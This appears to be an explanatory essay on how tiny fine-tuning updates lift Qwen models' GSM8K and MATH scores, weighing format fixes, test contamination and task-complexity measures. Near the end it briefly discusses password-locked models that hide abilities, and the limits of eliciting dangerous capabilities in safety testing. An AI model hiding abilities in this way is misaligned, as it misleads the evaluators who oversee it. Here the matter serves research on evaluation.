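GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so raising accuracy from 76% to 91% means about 200 more correct answers. Storing those answers at 10 bits each would take 2,000 bits, ten times the size of the update.

A general method can be much shorter than a list of answers, as the rule for addition is, so counting answers doesn't rule out that the 26 bytes store a method. But the method would have to cover understanding English, choosing the right operations and carrying them out, and it is hard to see how all that could fit. The phrase "work out the answer slowly" takes up 26 bytes, and an instruction like that helps only someone who can already solve the problem.

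Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) support this more directly in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They tried to adapt the open model Olmo3-7B to GSM8K, starting either from random weights or from weights trained on general text. The best result was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% from trained weights, so the adaptation methods depend on what the earlier training put into the weights.

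### Reasoning skill, answer format or familiar problems

The weights may have already held general mathematical skill, but the training could also have fixed a problem with how the model gives its answers. The starting scores make this second explanation a serious possibility.

| Model | Source | GSM8K | MATH or MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | Morris and colleagues, text | 76% | not given |
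| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | Morris and colleagues, table | 88.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model | Zeng and colleagues | 88.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* | 91.6% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | Kulkarni and colleagues | 91.7% | 75.4% |
| After training 13 numbers | Morris and colleagues, table | 91.8% | 74.6% |

Morris and colleagues took the starting scores in their table from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). All six match that paper's scores for the base model, which hasn't had the later training that produces the Instruct version. The scores for training all 7.6 billion parameters also come from the base model.

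The Instruct model's developers report a much higher starting point in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues independently measured almost the same scores in *How Low Can You Go* (2026). If Morris and colleagues did train the Instruct model, the right prompt and answer format could have produced about the same GSM8K and MATH scores without further training.

Kulkarni and colleagues also repeated the tiny-update training with a slightly different version of TinyLoRA. Updating up to four numbers in the Instruct model changed its scores on the two tests by at most 1.2 points. The base model improved much more, but the gain depended on whether the researchers sampled each token at random according to its probability or always took the most likely one. The table shows the effect of training 256 numbers by reinforcement learning.

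| Base model, Qwen2.5-7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, random sampling | 64.9% | 80.5% |
| GSM8K, most likely token | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| MATH500, random sampling | 43.5% | 60.4% |
| MATH500, most likely token | 64.0% | 67.1% |

On GSM8K, the update made the model more reliable when it sampled at random, but barely improved its accuracy when it always took the most likely token. That accuracy was already 88% before the update.

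In another case, an update of two numbers raised a smaller Qwen mathematics model's GSM8K score by 27 points. Part of that gain came from stopping the model from repeating itself until it ran out of space. Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models gained at most 1.9 points from reinforcement learning on up to four numbers.

Familiarity with the test problems is another possible explanation. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have trained on similar examples. Qwen's developers removed a training text if it shared at least 13 tokens with a test question, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent, and those tokens made up at least 60% of the shorter text. This filter catches close copies but could miss reworded problems. Llama's weaker response to small updates fits this explanation, though the models differ in many other ways.

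Zeng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can do more than make existing answers more likely. They trained all 24 billion parameters of a Mistral model and compared it with the original on competition problems. Even when each model had up to 128 attempts per problem, the trained one solved 13 to 30 percentage points more. But 128 attempts can miss solutions that the original model produces only rarely. An update to 24 billion parameters can also hold more new information than an update to 13.

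In all of these explanations, the skill was already in the weights before the training, not added by the 208 bits. The weights may have held a general method, familiar solutions or good answers in the wrong format. The explanations differ in how well hidden the ability was, and for the Instruct model it may hardly have been hidden.

### The shortest program that reaches a given score

The number of trained parameters measures only one way of bringing out an ability, and a short prompt may do the same job. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put such methods on one scale by treating each as a computer program and measuring its length in bits. For a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, the complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score:

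$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

This extends Kolmogorov complexity from printing one exact string to performing a task well enough. The conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can use a model's weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

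The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

If solving school mathematics took a program of 100 million bits without a model and 5,000 bits with one, the model would contain 99,995,000 bits of information about the task. That information can't exceed the length of the shortest description of the weights, apart from a small constant, because a program could include that description and use the weights to solve the task. The limit on a model's total capacity therefore also limits how much information it can contain about an ability.

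In the experiments, a program is a Python script and the data it needs to adapt the model, which may be a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of an adapter. Standard software libraries don't count towards its length. The script for using an adapter takes 8,376 bits, so the 208 bits of a 13-number update would be a small part of the program's length.

Without adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), which Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare to a single image file, raised it to 78.4%. Much longer programs brought little further improvement.

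Reaching the best score took far more information in some pretrained models. Olmo3-7B needed about 0.6 megabytes for GSM8K and 3 megabytes for a test of following instructions. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. Post-training is the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. After it, programs longer than about 1 kilobyte made little difference to the score. The pretrained model could already be adapted to do well, and post-training greatly reduced the information needed to adapt it.

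Part of this drop may come from the post-training data, which included training examples for both tests. The 6.2-gigabyte figure is also weak evidence about what SmolLM3 contained, because a program of that size has room for a complete new set of weights. The skill could be in the program instead of the model.

The figure may also be much too high. All the training examples for the task take up only about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes, when compressed with the model. If the training run can be repeated exactly, a program containing the examples and the training instructions would produce the same weights in less than a thousandth as many bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar argument against earlier work that stored the changes from fine-tuning at about 1 bit per parameter.

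### When success could be luck

If a short program or update brings out an ability, this shows that the model already had the ability, provided that the program or update also works on questions outside the set used to find it. Someone who tries many programs or updates on the same questions will eventually find one that does well by chance.

Kulkarni and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched for updates to the Instruct model by testing candidates directly. When they searched over four numbers, the best updates improved training performance by an estimated 2.3 points but lowered MATH500 performance by 1.0 point on average.

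In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues published bounds on how much of a training score can be luck. An update of $C$ bits can take at most $2^C$ values, so a smaller update leaves fewer chances for a lucky fit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is now the chance that the guarantee fails, accuracy on new problems is lower than accuracy on $m$ training problems by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2 \ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

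This formula leaves out a small correction for randomness in the model's answers. For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, the limit is about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a LoRA adapter with 3 million 16-bit numbers, the formula gives far more than 100 points, so it provides no guarantee.

Zhu and colleagues applied their bounds to a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51% above the original model's and 6 to 11% below the tuned model's measured accuracy. The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source. It also requires the original model to be independent of the training problems, so it fails if the model saw them in pretraining.

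### Why a failed search proves little

There are $2^{208}$ possible settings of 13 16-bit numbers, or about $4 \times 10^{62}$. Training doesn't have to try them one by one, because partial success shows which changes help. In four model families, Kulkarni and colleagues' search needed about 2,000 attempts at problems to beat the final result of reinforcement learning, which used about 101,000. But if a model never gives a right answer without the key, the search has no partial success to guide it, which is also why reinforcement learning failed on some password-locked models.

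Small improvements are also hard to detect. Kulkarni and colleagues scored each candidate update on 256 problems, with a standard error of up to about 3 points. They calculate that telling apart two updates that differ by one point takes about 61 of these tests for each update. An entire search had only about 497 tests, so even with few numbers to set, it couldn't rule out that some update was better than the original model.

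Training a small update directly can fail to find a short key even when one exists. Zhu and colleagues used teachers that could explore with large adapters before passing on what they had learned to tiny ones. When the researchers trained the tiny adapters directly, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average.

In safety testing, a program that gets the model to perform the task gives only an upper bound on $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, the length of the shortest such program. Someone may later find a shorter one, and no general procedure can compute the minimum.

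Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that their measure could help developers decide whether to release a model's weights. If the weights contain little information about a dangerous task, releasing them doesn't make the task much easier. But showing that they contain little requires a lower bound on the information needed to get the model to perform the task, unless a short program can already perform it without the model. Experiments like these can prove that a small amount of information is enough, but a failed search doesn't prove that more is needed.
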